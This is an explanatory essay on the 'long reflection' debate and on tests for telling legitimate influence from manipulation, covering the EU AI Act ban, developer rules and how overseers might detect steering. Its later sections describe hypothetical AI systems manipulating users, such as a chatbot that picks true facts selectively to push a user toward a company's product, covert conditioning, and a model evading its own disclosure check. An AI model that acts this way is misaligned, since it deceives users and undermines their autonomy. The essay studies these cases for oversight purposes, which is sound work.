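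In the meantime, nobody may settle other star systems or commit civilisation to one plan. MacAskill also thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He thinks people should commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge, more empathy and more time. In a later book he adds that people should discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by those in power. He would keep societies diverse and let people move between them fairly freely, since emigration is some evidence that the place people choose is better for them. He would also prevent any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, which might require limiting countries' populations.

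MacAskill hopes people will eventually converge on an answer. If they don't, they might compromise, with one part of civilisation pursuing art and human flourishing and another pursuing bliss. He has also considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade, but he worries that many would miss the correct answer if there is one.

The main advantage over Yudkowsky's procedure is that real people take part, so they can object if they dislike where the debate is going. An AI that predicts the debate has to predict their objections too.

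### Why wait?

MacAskill's argument depends on three claims: people's present values probably contain serious errors, they can find some of these errors through reflection, and waiting does little harm compared with making a mistake permanent.

He supports the first claim with history. Aristotle was very intelligent and took ethics seriously, but defended slavery, arguing that some people could have a good life only if others were slaves. Our generation is unlikely to be the first to have avoided errors this large. The Arbital entries make a similar point about the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

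We judge Aristotle by our own values, but his defence of slavery rested partly on the factual claim that people need slaves to live well. That claim was false, since many people now live well without slaves, and anyone who shared his other values could have learned this. Reflection is most clearly useful when a moral view depends on a mistaken belief or conflicts with something else the person cares about. It is less clear that reflection can correct a value that rests on no belief and conflicts with nothing else the person cares about.

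The third claim depends on the length of the future. If civilisation could last for another billion years on Earth, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. A million years would be about a month. MacAskill compares this to the time someone spends thinking before choosing a career. If the only loss from delay is time, reflecting for 10,000 years is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything of value by more than one in 100,000.

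Delay loses little only if the waiting itself is safe. Suppose each year of reflection carries a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster. Over 10,000 years, the total risk is about 1%, a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. Over a million years, it is about 63%. This is why MacAskill wants people to reduce extinction risk almost to zero first. Delay may also harm people who live during the reflection, if it holds back a technology that would have saved their lives.

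The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different worry, which is mainly about futures where events pass a point of no return before anyone has reflected. He thinks that if careful, well-meaning people end up in control and are willing to change course, most of the worst futures have already been avoided. So the prospect of a long reflection is not a reason to leave today's moral questions to our descendants, because the answers to some of them, including which risks to reduce first, affect whether the reflection will take place.

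The EA Forum entry reports a related criticism. To make humanity safe, people may have to make irreversible decisions about world government, settling space or enhancing their own minds before the long reflection that was supposed to inform them. For example, an authority strong enough to prevent every engineered pandemic might be impossible to abolish later. MacAskill and Ord could reasonably answer that people need only make as few such decisions as possible, but some of the most important choices will then still be made with today's values.

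### Three problems with idealised values

Both procedures assume that their results deserve some authority. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a view on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation. He once took a version of this view as his best guess about the nature of ethics, but came to doubt it. He finds three problems with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

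Indeterminacy means that there may be no single idealised self for a person to become. Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. It is unclear whether her idealised self would have read it. She will think the novel opened her eyes if she reads it, but will regard it as brainwashing if she doesn't. More information won't settle the question, because she already knows what the book would do to her.

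She might try to settle the matter by asking which process of idealisation is the right one. If she answers that it is the process her idealised self would choose, her answer is circular, because she still has to say which idealised self she means. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to pick one using the best voting system. It also isn't enough for a process to produce people who approve of it, since if someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she might afterwards describe this as seeing the light.

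She could instead use whichever process she favours now. That avoids the circularity but leaves no way to correct mistakes in her present views about how to reflect. For example, if she saw no harm in staring at hypnotic pixels, her idealised self would be a product of the pixels.

Passivity is a problem even for someone who has completed the process. A woman who knows every relevant fact may still ask what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do if she knew every relevant fact. She already knows them, so this gives her no guidance, and at some point she has to decide. Carlsmith also mentions a friend who was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because the fact that he would become such a person under certain conditions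 is just one more fact for him to respond to.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and can't discover all of them by working out what they would choose. He still finds idealised selves useful as advisers. He also allows that the problems may matter less in practice than in theory, because very different processes of reflection can reach the same answer. For example, none of the people he could plausibly become after reflection would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake.

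Yudkowsky's confidence in these advisers falls as they become stranger. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light among tiny mirrors and can't explain why. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky's rules would give little weight to the demand for mirrors but more to the warning about puppies. But if the being went on to warn against every alternative to the mirrors, it would in effect be giving an order. An AI would have to consider such warnings together and require as much certainty as it would for a positive instruction.

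One reader of Carlsmith suggests proceeding in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. This works well at first, when the obvious improvements are to get people out of danger and stop them from fighting. The reader admits that the easy steps soon run out, and that even the early ones involve value judgements.

So values reached by reflection deserve more weight than present ones when many different ways of reflecting lead to them and the person can follow the reasons. When different ways of reflecting lead to different values, Marta can learn her options by reflecting, but she still has to choose among them.

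### Hearing the same arguments in a different order

Results may diverge even when people start in the same place and hear the same arguments. Suppose that Marta is undecided about pacifism and will hear two arguments:

- **The argument from self-deception.** People who prepare for war soon find reasons to fight one. She should therefore distrust any persuasive case for using force.
- **The argument from clean hands.** People who refuse to fight often protect their own innocence at someone else's expense. She should therefore distrust any principle that lets her stay out of a fight.

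Whichever argument she hears first gives her a reason to discount the other. If she hears about self-deception first, the argument from clean hands will sound like the kind of persuasive case she has just learned to distrust, and if she hears about clean hands first, the argument from self-deception will sound like an excuse.

We can roughly represent Marta's view as a number that is positive if she leans toward pacifism and negative if she leans against it. She starts at 0. An argument moves her by 1 if she is undecided or already leans its way, but by only 0.25 if she leans the other way. If she considers the self-deception argument before the clean hands argument, she moves to $+1$ and then back to $+0.75$. The reverse order takes her to $-1$ and then back to $-0.75$.

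More time makes the difference larger. If she hears both arguments ten times in the same order, she ends at $+7.5$ or $-7.5$. In either case, she has made no factual mistake and could say she had considered all the arguments many times.

Yudkowsky saw a similar difficulty in his own proposal. An AI might reach different final definitions of volition depending on which satisfactory definition it started with, and each final definition would be acceptable by its own standard.

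Vladimir Nesov, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, has suggested that the legitimacy of each possible course of reflection could be judged from the standpoint of the others. Marta would not have to trust any one future self. An AI could in principle work out many ways her values might develop, then ask the version of her at the end of each path which other paths were acceptable.

Letting all of a person's possible future selves vote on whether each path of reflection was legitimate is better than letting each self approve its own path. Imagine 100 possible Martas, of whom 45 end up as pacifists, 45 end up rejecting pacifism, and 10 join a cult. The pacifists and their opponents could accept each other's paths as fair while disagreeing with the conclusions, since legitimacy depends on the process. Each of those paths would then get 90 votes. The cult members would approve of one another,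 but their path would lose with only 10 votes.

If 60 of the 100 had joined the cult, however, the cult's path would win. The result depends on which possible futures the AI includes and how much weight each one gets. Someone has to decide that before any of the future Martas can vote, and asking them how to decide would start the circle again. Nesov's suggestion therefore doesn't escape the circle, but it does make it harder for a strange or isolated process to pass, which is useful if the initial set is broad and includes few corrupted paths.

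It is also unclear who would protect the vote. In the discussion under Dai (2026), *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one participant doubts that Nesov's suggestion quite works and says it would require a "Sysop", Yudkowsky's old term for an AI that manages the whole environment people live in, much as an administrator manages a computer system.

### How reflection changes the person reflecting

Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* divides reflection into an environment, which is what a person has available, and a strategy, which is how she uses it. His favourite environment is a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and the means to run experiments on simulated copies of himself. One copy could read the philosopher Derek Parfit before discovering LessWrong, and another could do so in the opposite order. Copies could also live as someone of another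 sex or social class and report what they learned.

This would let Marta find out how much the order of arguments affects her. But Gloor points out that each of the many decisions she makes about the setup could influence the result. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her thinking. If she invites other people, she may want to impress them, or come to share the values of those she loves. If she increases her intelligence or her range of emotions, she has to decide whether she still trusts the person she becomes. Even an adviser that tries to be neutral has to choose how to phrase things.

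The comfort of the house matters too, because people often commit to a cause when they see suffering and feel desperate to stop it. In Gloor's house the outside world is on pause, so there is nobody to rescue. Marta's pacifism grew partly out of her friendships in the peace group and her refusal of a job, and she might never have formed such a commitment if she had thought about war in perfect safety. Values formed by the lake would be different, though Gloor doesn't say they would be worse, and Marta would have to decide whether the difference was a distortion.

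Without competition, people may think more honestly because they have no rivals to impress. But they may also adopt values so detached from ordinary motives that they couldn't live by them in any other setting.

Long reflection could go plainly wrong in several ways. Someone who starts an experiment to compare kinds of pleasure might spend centuries in it and forget why she began. She might tire of the enormous range of options and settle on an answer just to finish. An outsider who could simulate her reflection might look for a way to influence its outcome.

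Gloor distinguishes open-minded strategies, in which a person puts off forming convictions while she learns, from conservative ones, in which she protects some convictions from the start. An open-minded strategy has to become more conservative eventually or it will never produce an answer. If there were moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the right time to form a conviction would be when she could see the relevant fact. Gloor doubts that such facts exist and concludes that there is no right time. Designing a good reflection takes moral judgement, so anyone who can do it may also be able to form some moral convictions now.

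In a comment on Carlsmith, Gloor rejects the argument that deferring to reflection is safer because Marta gains a lot if all reflections agree and loses nothing if they don't. Someone with no settled values has little to lose by deferring. But if Marta was already firmly committed to nonviolence at twenty-six, and different reflections would lead her to different values, she could give up something she cared about for a nearly arbitrary result.

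### Thinking harder in a status game

Gloor mostly considers a person who wants to find out what she should value, but many people may not want to. *Reminder*, a post on LessWrong, observes that AI researchers often assume the person an AI should help is like them in being unsure of her values and willing to question them.

Wei Dai's worry that "morality is scary", because status games push people's values in frightening directions, challenges that assumption. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai describes human morality as in practice a kind of status game that discourages careful philosophy in most places. If he is right, extra time could do harm. Suppose the members of Marta's peace group admire whoever is strictest. At first they refuse jobs in the arms industry. A few years later the most admired members refuse to pay taxes that fund the army, and after that they refuse to eat with people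 who pay them. Members have arguments for each step, and anyone who questions it loses standing. If the group reflected for a thousand years under these conditions, it might become stricter without becoming wiser.

Dai therefore thinks that "long reflection" is a misleading name, because it suggests that people mainly lack time. He proposes a "long self-correction" to deal with other flaws first. People are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are, they want power and status but rarely discuss it, and flattery or a plausible theory can easily mislead them. He admits that nobody knows how to fix some of these flaws. He has hope because people seem to have made progress on them over long periods, for reasons that remain mysterious, and might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop the process for good.

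Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thinks philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have together produced great moral improvement over thousands of years, in a very messy way, and that the long reflection would continue this. He would be cautious about turning it into a formal procedure, which might get stuck. This answers part of Dai's worry, since no single group's status game would dominate a process with so many participants.

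Ord and Dai still disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. Dai thinks humanity will be safe only once it has corrected most of its flaws, because until then people could steer the reflection somewhere terrible or end it early out of overconfidence. If Dai is right, the long reflection can't begin under the conditions that MacAskill and Ord set for it, and the assumption that little is lost by waiting is false for much of the period.

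### Who would enforce the wait?

Suppose that 1,000 groups can send settlers to another star system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. Over 10,000 years we should expect about ten launches, with a chance of about 0.005% that there are none. A reflection this long would therefore still need an overseer to watch every group and stop the ones that try to leave, although this overseer would limit what people do rather than what they value.

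The economist Robin Hanson thinks the overseer would need far more power than that. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that ordinary life is full of changes that are too hard to reverse. Many small choices in the same direction transform a society over a few decades. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much closer coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says this coordination could fairly be called world government.

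He also expects the restrictions to change people's values. Generations who grew up in a static world of debate would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the regime might last forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

The best reply is to forbid much less. In the discussion of Hanson's post, one participant suggests banning only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allowing those that are just very hard to reverse. Another answers that this depends on the resources available, because with enough of them hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. That is a fair objection to a general rule, but people could still agree to ban a short list of actions, such as settling other stars or giving an AI permanent control. Hanson himself accepts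 that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

The veto problem also has a partial remedy. The reflection could end on a fixed date unless a large majority voted to extend it, so a small group could not prolong it forever. But then a minority in a hurry could block every extension, and people might have to stop before they were ready.

Other defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. Without any restraint, humanity might go extinct, or competition might produce a future with little that people now care about. This is a good reason to accept some restrictions, though it doesn't show that a global authority could keep them mild for 10,000 years.

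A writer who posts as Larks on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that people should look hard for moral mistakes but thinks a long pause would make them worse at finding them. Larks reads MacAskill's proposal as likely to restrict economic growth, but admits that the text doesn't clearly say so. Business and war reward people who follow evidence, because firms lose money and armies lose wars when they misunderstand the world. Larks argues that universities have fewer such checks, so academics can repeat an analysis until it gives the answer their colleagues want. A ban on lying wouldn't stop this, because the academics may never lie.

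Without growth, people could become richer only at others' expense. Larks expects them to put their effort into politics and to use moral arguments as propaganda for their own claims. A limit on countries' populations might also force a country near its limit to turn immigrants away, although migration was supposed to show which societies are better to live in. If births took a country over the limit, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the rule without atrocities.

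Larks is right that thinking needs to be informed by experience. A reader of Dai's post describes a teenager who believes she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. But competition mainly rewards accurate beliefs about how to win. Societies that kept slaves also grew rich and won wars, so it is doubtful that competition corrects moral errors.

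Larks would rather let reflection, growth and settlement of other galaxies happen at the same time. Growth and reflection could well go together, and MacAskill could accept that without conceding much. Settlement is different because people couldn't undo it. The doctor can leave her job, but if settlers had already rebuilt a galaxy around a mistaken value, there might be nobody left who wanted to change it.

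A much shorter pause would be easier to enforce. One commenter suggests that a moratorium of a few decades on the most powerful AI, extended until governments reached some agreement, might count as a long reflection. With the same 1,000 groups and the same odds, the chance that at least one breaks a fifty-year ban is about 5%. Fifty years is enough time to study a few moral questions closely and to let a generation grow up with the arguments, but people took far longer to turn against slavery.

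## How can legitimate influence be told from manipulation?

Limits on the means of influence and procedures for reflection both require a way to recognise manipulation. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawmakers have proposed several tests. These mostly classify brainwashing as manipulation and independent study as legitimate, but they give different results for the cases in between, which probably include Marta's ten years of conversations.

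### Three ways to come to love jazz

Nora Ammann judges a value change by how it came about. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that the friend he went with hears something he is missing. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz when a recommender system starts showing him videos about it. A few weeks later he is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

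All three end up with the same harmless value, so any objection to Elsa's case has to be about the process. Ammann judges the process by how far the person determined it and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel started the process himself and could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods undermined her control over what followed. Ammann calls Finley's case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The company's commercial interests shaped what the system showed, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but Finley could still have closed the app.

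She acknowledges that the test is an incomplete starting point. She wants to apply it next to parenting and education, which will be difficult. Children don't choose their parents' religion and can't stop their parents from teaching it, yet few people think all upbringing is illegitimate.

The meaning of "could have stopped" is also unclear. Suppose the cult never locks its doors. Elsa could leave whenever she wanted, but the cult's methods ensure that she never wants to. The test therefore has to cover how the process affects her wish to stop. But Daniel's wish to stop also fades as he starts to enjoy the music. If we say that his fades for a good reason and hers doesn't, we are judging reasons as well as control.

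Some of Ammann's readers had the opposite worry, that the test is too strict. One compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Another mentioned antidepressants, which may change what a depressed person cares about through chemical effects she can't control. In both cases the person can still decide whether to start, so perhaps control at the beginning is sometimes enough. By that standard, the drug's influence would be legitimate if the patient knew what it does, but the cult's influence on Elsa would not be, because she didn't know what she was starting.

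Two invented cases are harder to judge. In the first, Grace asks a chatbot what to do with her free evenings. The company that runs it also sells concert tickets and has trained the chatbot to win people over to jazz. The chatbot tells her only true things, such as that two songwriters she admires learned from jazz musicians and that the local jazz club is friendly to beginners. It doesn't mention the choir that meets in her street, which would suit her just as well, and after a year she loves jazz.

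Tom's wife loves jazz and he wants to share it with her. He asks his assistant to make him love it, using whatever method works, and not to tell him when it is doing so. The assistant plays jazz quietly when he has had good news or is laughing with friends, so that he comes to associate the music with happiness. He can cancel the instruction whenever he likes.

### Influence that the person cannot see

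The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so. Someone who persuades her offers reasons she can examine, and someone who coerces her removes every acceptable option but one, which she knows. In both cases she still makes the decision herself, whereas a manipulator interferes with how she makes it.

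People never see everything that influences them, so this account needs a standard for how much must be visible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it doesn't have to, because a smoker can easily guess why the pictures are there. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to print them, the influence would be hidden, because the smoker's reasonable guess would be wrong.

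We can therefore check for manipulation by comparing what the person reasonably assumes with what is really happening. Grace wrongly assumes that the chatbot is choosing suggestions to suit her. Tom knows that the assistant is influencing him and why, but not when. Finley's case is less clear. Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden, so their definition would exclude a recommender that steers people without anyone intending it, even though Finley's experience would be the same either way.

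Open influence is a bigger problem for the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though the target almost certainly notices them. Some philosophers answer that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Susser and colleagues respond that someone who can't resist open pressure has been coerced, and that someone who could resist but gives in has acted on bad reasons.

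That keeps the definition simple but doesn't help an overseer much. Suppose Marta's husband sulked for days whenever she saw her friends from the peace group, until she stopped seeing them and then stopped agreeing with them. She would have known all along what he was doing. Someone trying to protect her from illegitimate influence would want to guard against this too, whatever we call it.

### Getting round a person's reason

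Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers hypnosis, drugs and the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink. It correctly covers Elsa, but it also covers Tom, whom the assistant is conditioning at his own request. It misses Grace, who thinks carefully about everything the chatbot tells her.

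The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who quotes the Bible so that religious voters will conclude that he is like them. The trick works only because the voters can reason from the quotations to that conclusion. Selected facts can work in the same way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

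If we broaden manipulation to mean any influence that isn't rational, the term covers far too much. Photographs of road accidents can discourage people from texting while driving without telling them anything new, and people dress up for interviews even though a good suit does little to justify the impression it makes. The term would also cover how Daniel came to love jazz, because he did so by listening until he liked it, not through argument, and people come to much of what they value that way.

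On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should not stay on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Noggle's account explains what is wrong in Grace's case better than the other accounts do. Each of her beliefs is true, but the chatbot keeps her attention on jazz and away from the choir.

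Philosophers who accept this general approach disagree about whose standards count. If the standards are the influencer's own, a sincere cult leader who believes everyone ought to love jazz is not tricking anyone. If the standards are objective, someone has to decide which desires and emotions are appropriate, and in a dispute about pacifism each side will say the other's are inappropriate.

Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure that falls short of coercion, because trickery alone doesn't cover nagging or sulking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. That is a fair objection to a definition, but an overseer could look for both without knowing why both count as manipulation.

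### Asking the person

Perhaps the simplest test is whether the person approves of the influence. If the approval has to come beforehand, Daniel and Tom pass and Grace and Finley don't. Elsa approved only of the first few meetings.

Requiring people to approve a change in their values beforehand blocks growth that nobody foresees. A man who despises foreigners would wrongly refuse to become someone who cares about them. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that even someone who agrees to a change is partly guessing what it will be like.

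Prior approval can also be too weak a test. In a thought experiment that one of Ammann's readers mentions, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He might accept the first, since the change is small and the money could save many lives. By the twentieth, murder troubles him less, so the next pill is easier to accept. He approves of every step beforehand but ends up with values he would have rejected at the start.

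Approval afterwards is an even less reliable test. All five people in these examples are glad they love jazz, but like Marta at thirty-six, they are judging by their new values, so we can't use their approval to distinguish Elsa's case from Daniel's.

Surveys make this worse if they reach only the people who stayed. One of Ammann's readers remarked that keeping even 1% of recruits is a good result for a cult. Suppose a cult recruits 1,000 people, 990 leave in disgust and the ten who remain are delighted. A survey of members would find 100% approval, even though only 1% of all recruits approve. A company could make the same mistake by asking only its current users whether they are happy with how its assistant has influenced them.

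Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after a possible change. A social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. A conflict between the two answers would be a useful warning. But they note that the company may not like the answers, and that doing what people want would sometimes be wrong. If the two answers agree, that may only mean that the person's values had shifted before the first question.

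### Looking at how the value began

Historical accounts of autonomy, which are based on a value's origins, are meant to improve on the test of later approval. John Christman's test is, roughly, whether the person would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came to have it. Elsa might love jazz and still be horrified to learn about the drugs. Grace might feel the same about the chatbot's omissions, while Tom would learn nothing he hadn't asked for.

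A thorough cult could also teach Elsa to be grateful for the drugs. Christman therefore requires that her reflection be free of distortion. The condition is sensible, but applying it requires a way to recognise distorted reflection, which is close to the problem the test was meant to solve.

Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has devoted herself to her work through years of her own choices. Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Afterward, nobody could tell the two apart by examining their minds, so Mele concludes that autonomy depends on the past as well as the present. On his view, people lack autonomy over a value if someone instilled it by bypassing their capacity to control their own mental lives, they didn't arrange for this, and they can't practically get rid of the value.

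Mele's test works well for Tom, who arranged the conditioning himself, but it was designed for drastic cases in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation and notes that few philosophers have connected it with ordinary manipulation. The influence of Grace's chatbot depends on her thinking as she normally does, and it never bypasses her control over her mind.

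### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Most of these accounts assume a human manipulator. Carroll and colleagues ask how to recognise manipulation by an AI system that nobody designed to manipulate. They describe four dimensions that a definition might use and explain how researchers could measure each.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. In Finley's case, a recommendation affects Finley's taste, Finley's taste affects how many videos Finley watches tomorrow, and the system receives reward for videos watched. The system therefore has an incentive to change Finley's taste, because one path from its recommendation to its reward runs through that taste.

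An incentive to manipulate people doesn't prove that a system does so. A badly trained system may never learn to gain by changing people. A system can also manipulate without any incentive, for example if a language model has learned manipulative phrases from novels.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind, and they stress that its designers remain responsible. Researchers can test for intent by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adapts. Suppose engineers test the recommender on simulated users who currently enjoy jazz and chess videos equally but can become obsessed only with chess. If the system shifts to chess, it is probably pursuing the obsession. If it keeps recommending both, its effect on Finley was probably unintended.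 Such tests are much harder with a language model, because researchers can't easily rerun a ten-year conversation.

Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it just by asking users, who may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Even the system's designers may not fully understand it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that it fails for guilt trips.

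To assess harm, researchers have to compare a person with how she would have been without the system, which raises the difficulties of choosing a reference point. They also have to decide which changes are bad. For example, a system might prevent people from becoming more polarised, and whether that harms them is a political question.

A definition that required all four would be hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure intent. A definition that left out intent would count a system as manipulative even if it did something manipulative only once, at random, while trying out different actions. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence on people as manipulation, but that would include teaching software that orders maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding, which is useful only if it influences the pupil. Carroll and colleagues also think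 someone could meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

### The five cases compared

The table shows whether each test would count each case as manipulation. For the four dimensions, it shows which ones are present.

| Test | Daniel | Elsa | Finley | Grace | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of control over the process | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
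| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Only if someone intends it | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | No | Yes | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| Trickery or pressure | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| No approval beforehand | No | Yes, after the first meetings | Yes | Yes | No |
| No approval afterwards | No | No | No | No | No |
| Christman's history test | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No |
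| Mele's history test | No | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Four dimensions | None | All four | Incentive, some covertness | Incentive, intent, covertness | Incentive, intent |

Every test except approval afterwards identifies Elsa's case as manipulation. The tests disagree most about Grace's case, which is the most realistic of the five for a commercial assistant. Tests that look for damage to her reasoning or control miss the manipulation, while tests that compare what the chatbot was doing with what she thought it was doing detect it.

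The most useful question may be whether the person would have gone along with the process if she had understood it and could easily have stopped it. This combines Ammann's test with the question about hidden influence. Tom would have gone along with it, and he did. Grace might have accepted a chatbot that openly promoted jazz, but she would have listened to it differently. Open pressure needs a separate rule, since Marta would fully understand her husband's sulking.

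### The ban in European law

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
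2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide differently.
4. This causes somebody "significant harm", or is reasonably likely to.

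A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The guidelines take the broader view of manipulation on several disputed points. They include influence that people notice but can't resist, which would cover some open pressure. They also include systems that learn to manipulate without any human intending it, for example from manipulative training data or because manipulation earned good ratings. They cite consumer protection case law under which accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. Grace's chatbot might therefore meet the second condition, and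 perhaps the third.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, a provider's or deployer's intent to cause significant harm is sufficient but not necessary for the ban to apply. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that urges users to exercise without rest or water. If some users are likely to follow the advice and have heart attacks, the ban can apply even though the provider meant to keep them healthy. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law-firm commentary, interprets the guidelines as requiring intent, which the Commission's text doesn't support.

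The ban also does not cover "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World describes as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. This description leaves much of the philosophical dispute unresolved, because people disagree about which influences respect autonomy.

In practice, the fourth condition leaves most value change outside the ban. The guidelines count significant damage to physical or psychological health, or to financial or economic interests, as harm. Loving jazz doesn't harm Grace or Finley in any of these ways. An assistant that secretly turned Marta against pacifism would probably fall outside the ban too, unless she became ill or lost a good deal of money. The Commission mentions people's "value- and opinion-formation" when it explains subliminal techniques, but doesn't list the loss of a value as a harm.

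Lawmakers have good reasons to be cautious. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, and few people would want a regulator to rule on whether someone was better off as a pacifist. But an overseer of value change couldn't rely on the bans' threshold, because most value changes wouldn't meet it.

### The developers' own rules

AI companies have stricter rules for their models, which apply even when there is no serious harm. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test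 is close to Susser and colleagues' view, except that Claude applies it to its own influence.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a similar document, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of relevant facts or viewpoints as ways of steering. This closely describes Grace's chatbot, except that the agenda is that of the company selling tickets.

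Both rules allow Daniel's kind of learning and would restrain a chatbot that chose its facts to win Grace over. They are less clear about Tom, who sincerely asks an assistant to influence him in ways he won't notice. Neither rule gives outsiders a way to check whether a model follows it. A model could also pass its own disclosure check while steering people if it didn't represent what it was doing as steering.

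### What an overseer could observe

An overseer with access to an assistant's conversations could see whether Marta asked for the influence, whether she tried to change the subject, and what the assistant did next. It could also check factual claims. If the developer cooperated, it could examine what the assistant was rewarded for in training, and so whether the assistant had an incentive to change her.

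It could even detect some selective truth-telling. Suppose there are forty relevant facts about how Grace might spend her evenings, of which twenty favour jazz and twenty favour something else. If the chatbot chose ten at random, the chance that all ten would favour jazz is

$$\binom{20}{10} \Big/ \binom{40}{10} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}600}.$$

A subtler chatbot might give her seven facts for jazz and three against. A random selection would favour jazz at least that strongly about 14% of the time, so one conversation wouldn't prove that the chatbot was steering her. But over a hundred such conversations with different users, the chatbot would give 700 facts in favour of jazz, where random selection would average 500 with a standard deviation of only 14. An overseer that saw many conversations could therefore detect steering that no individual user could.

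But somebody has to list the forty facts and decide which choice each one supports. An honest adviser would also favour jazz if it suited Grace best, just as sincere arguments about pacifism may favour one side. The overseer has to infer whether the chatbot favours jazz for Grace's sake.

Intent also has to be inferred. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes several places to look for it, including the designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions and the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects are the most practical choice for an overseer, because it can assess them without knowing what anyone intended, much as a court does in a negligence case. If a company knows that its assistant tends to draw lonely users away from their friends and changes nothing, the overseer doesn't need to know whether the company wanted that result.

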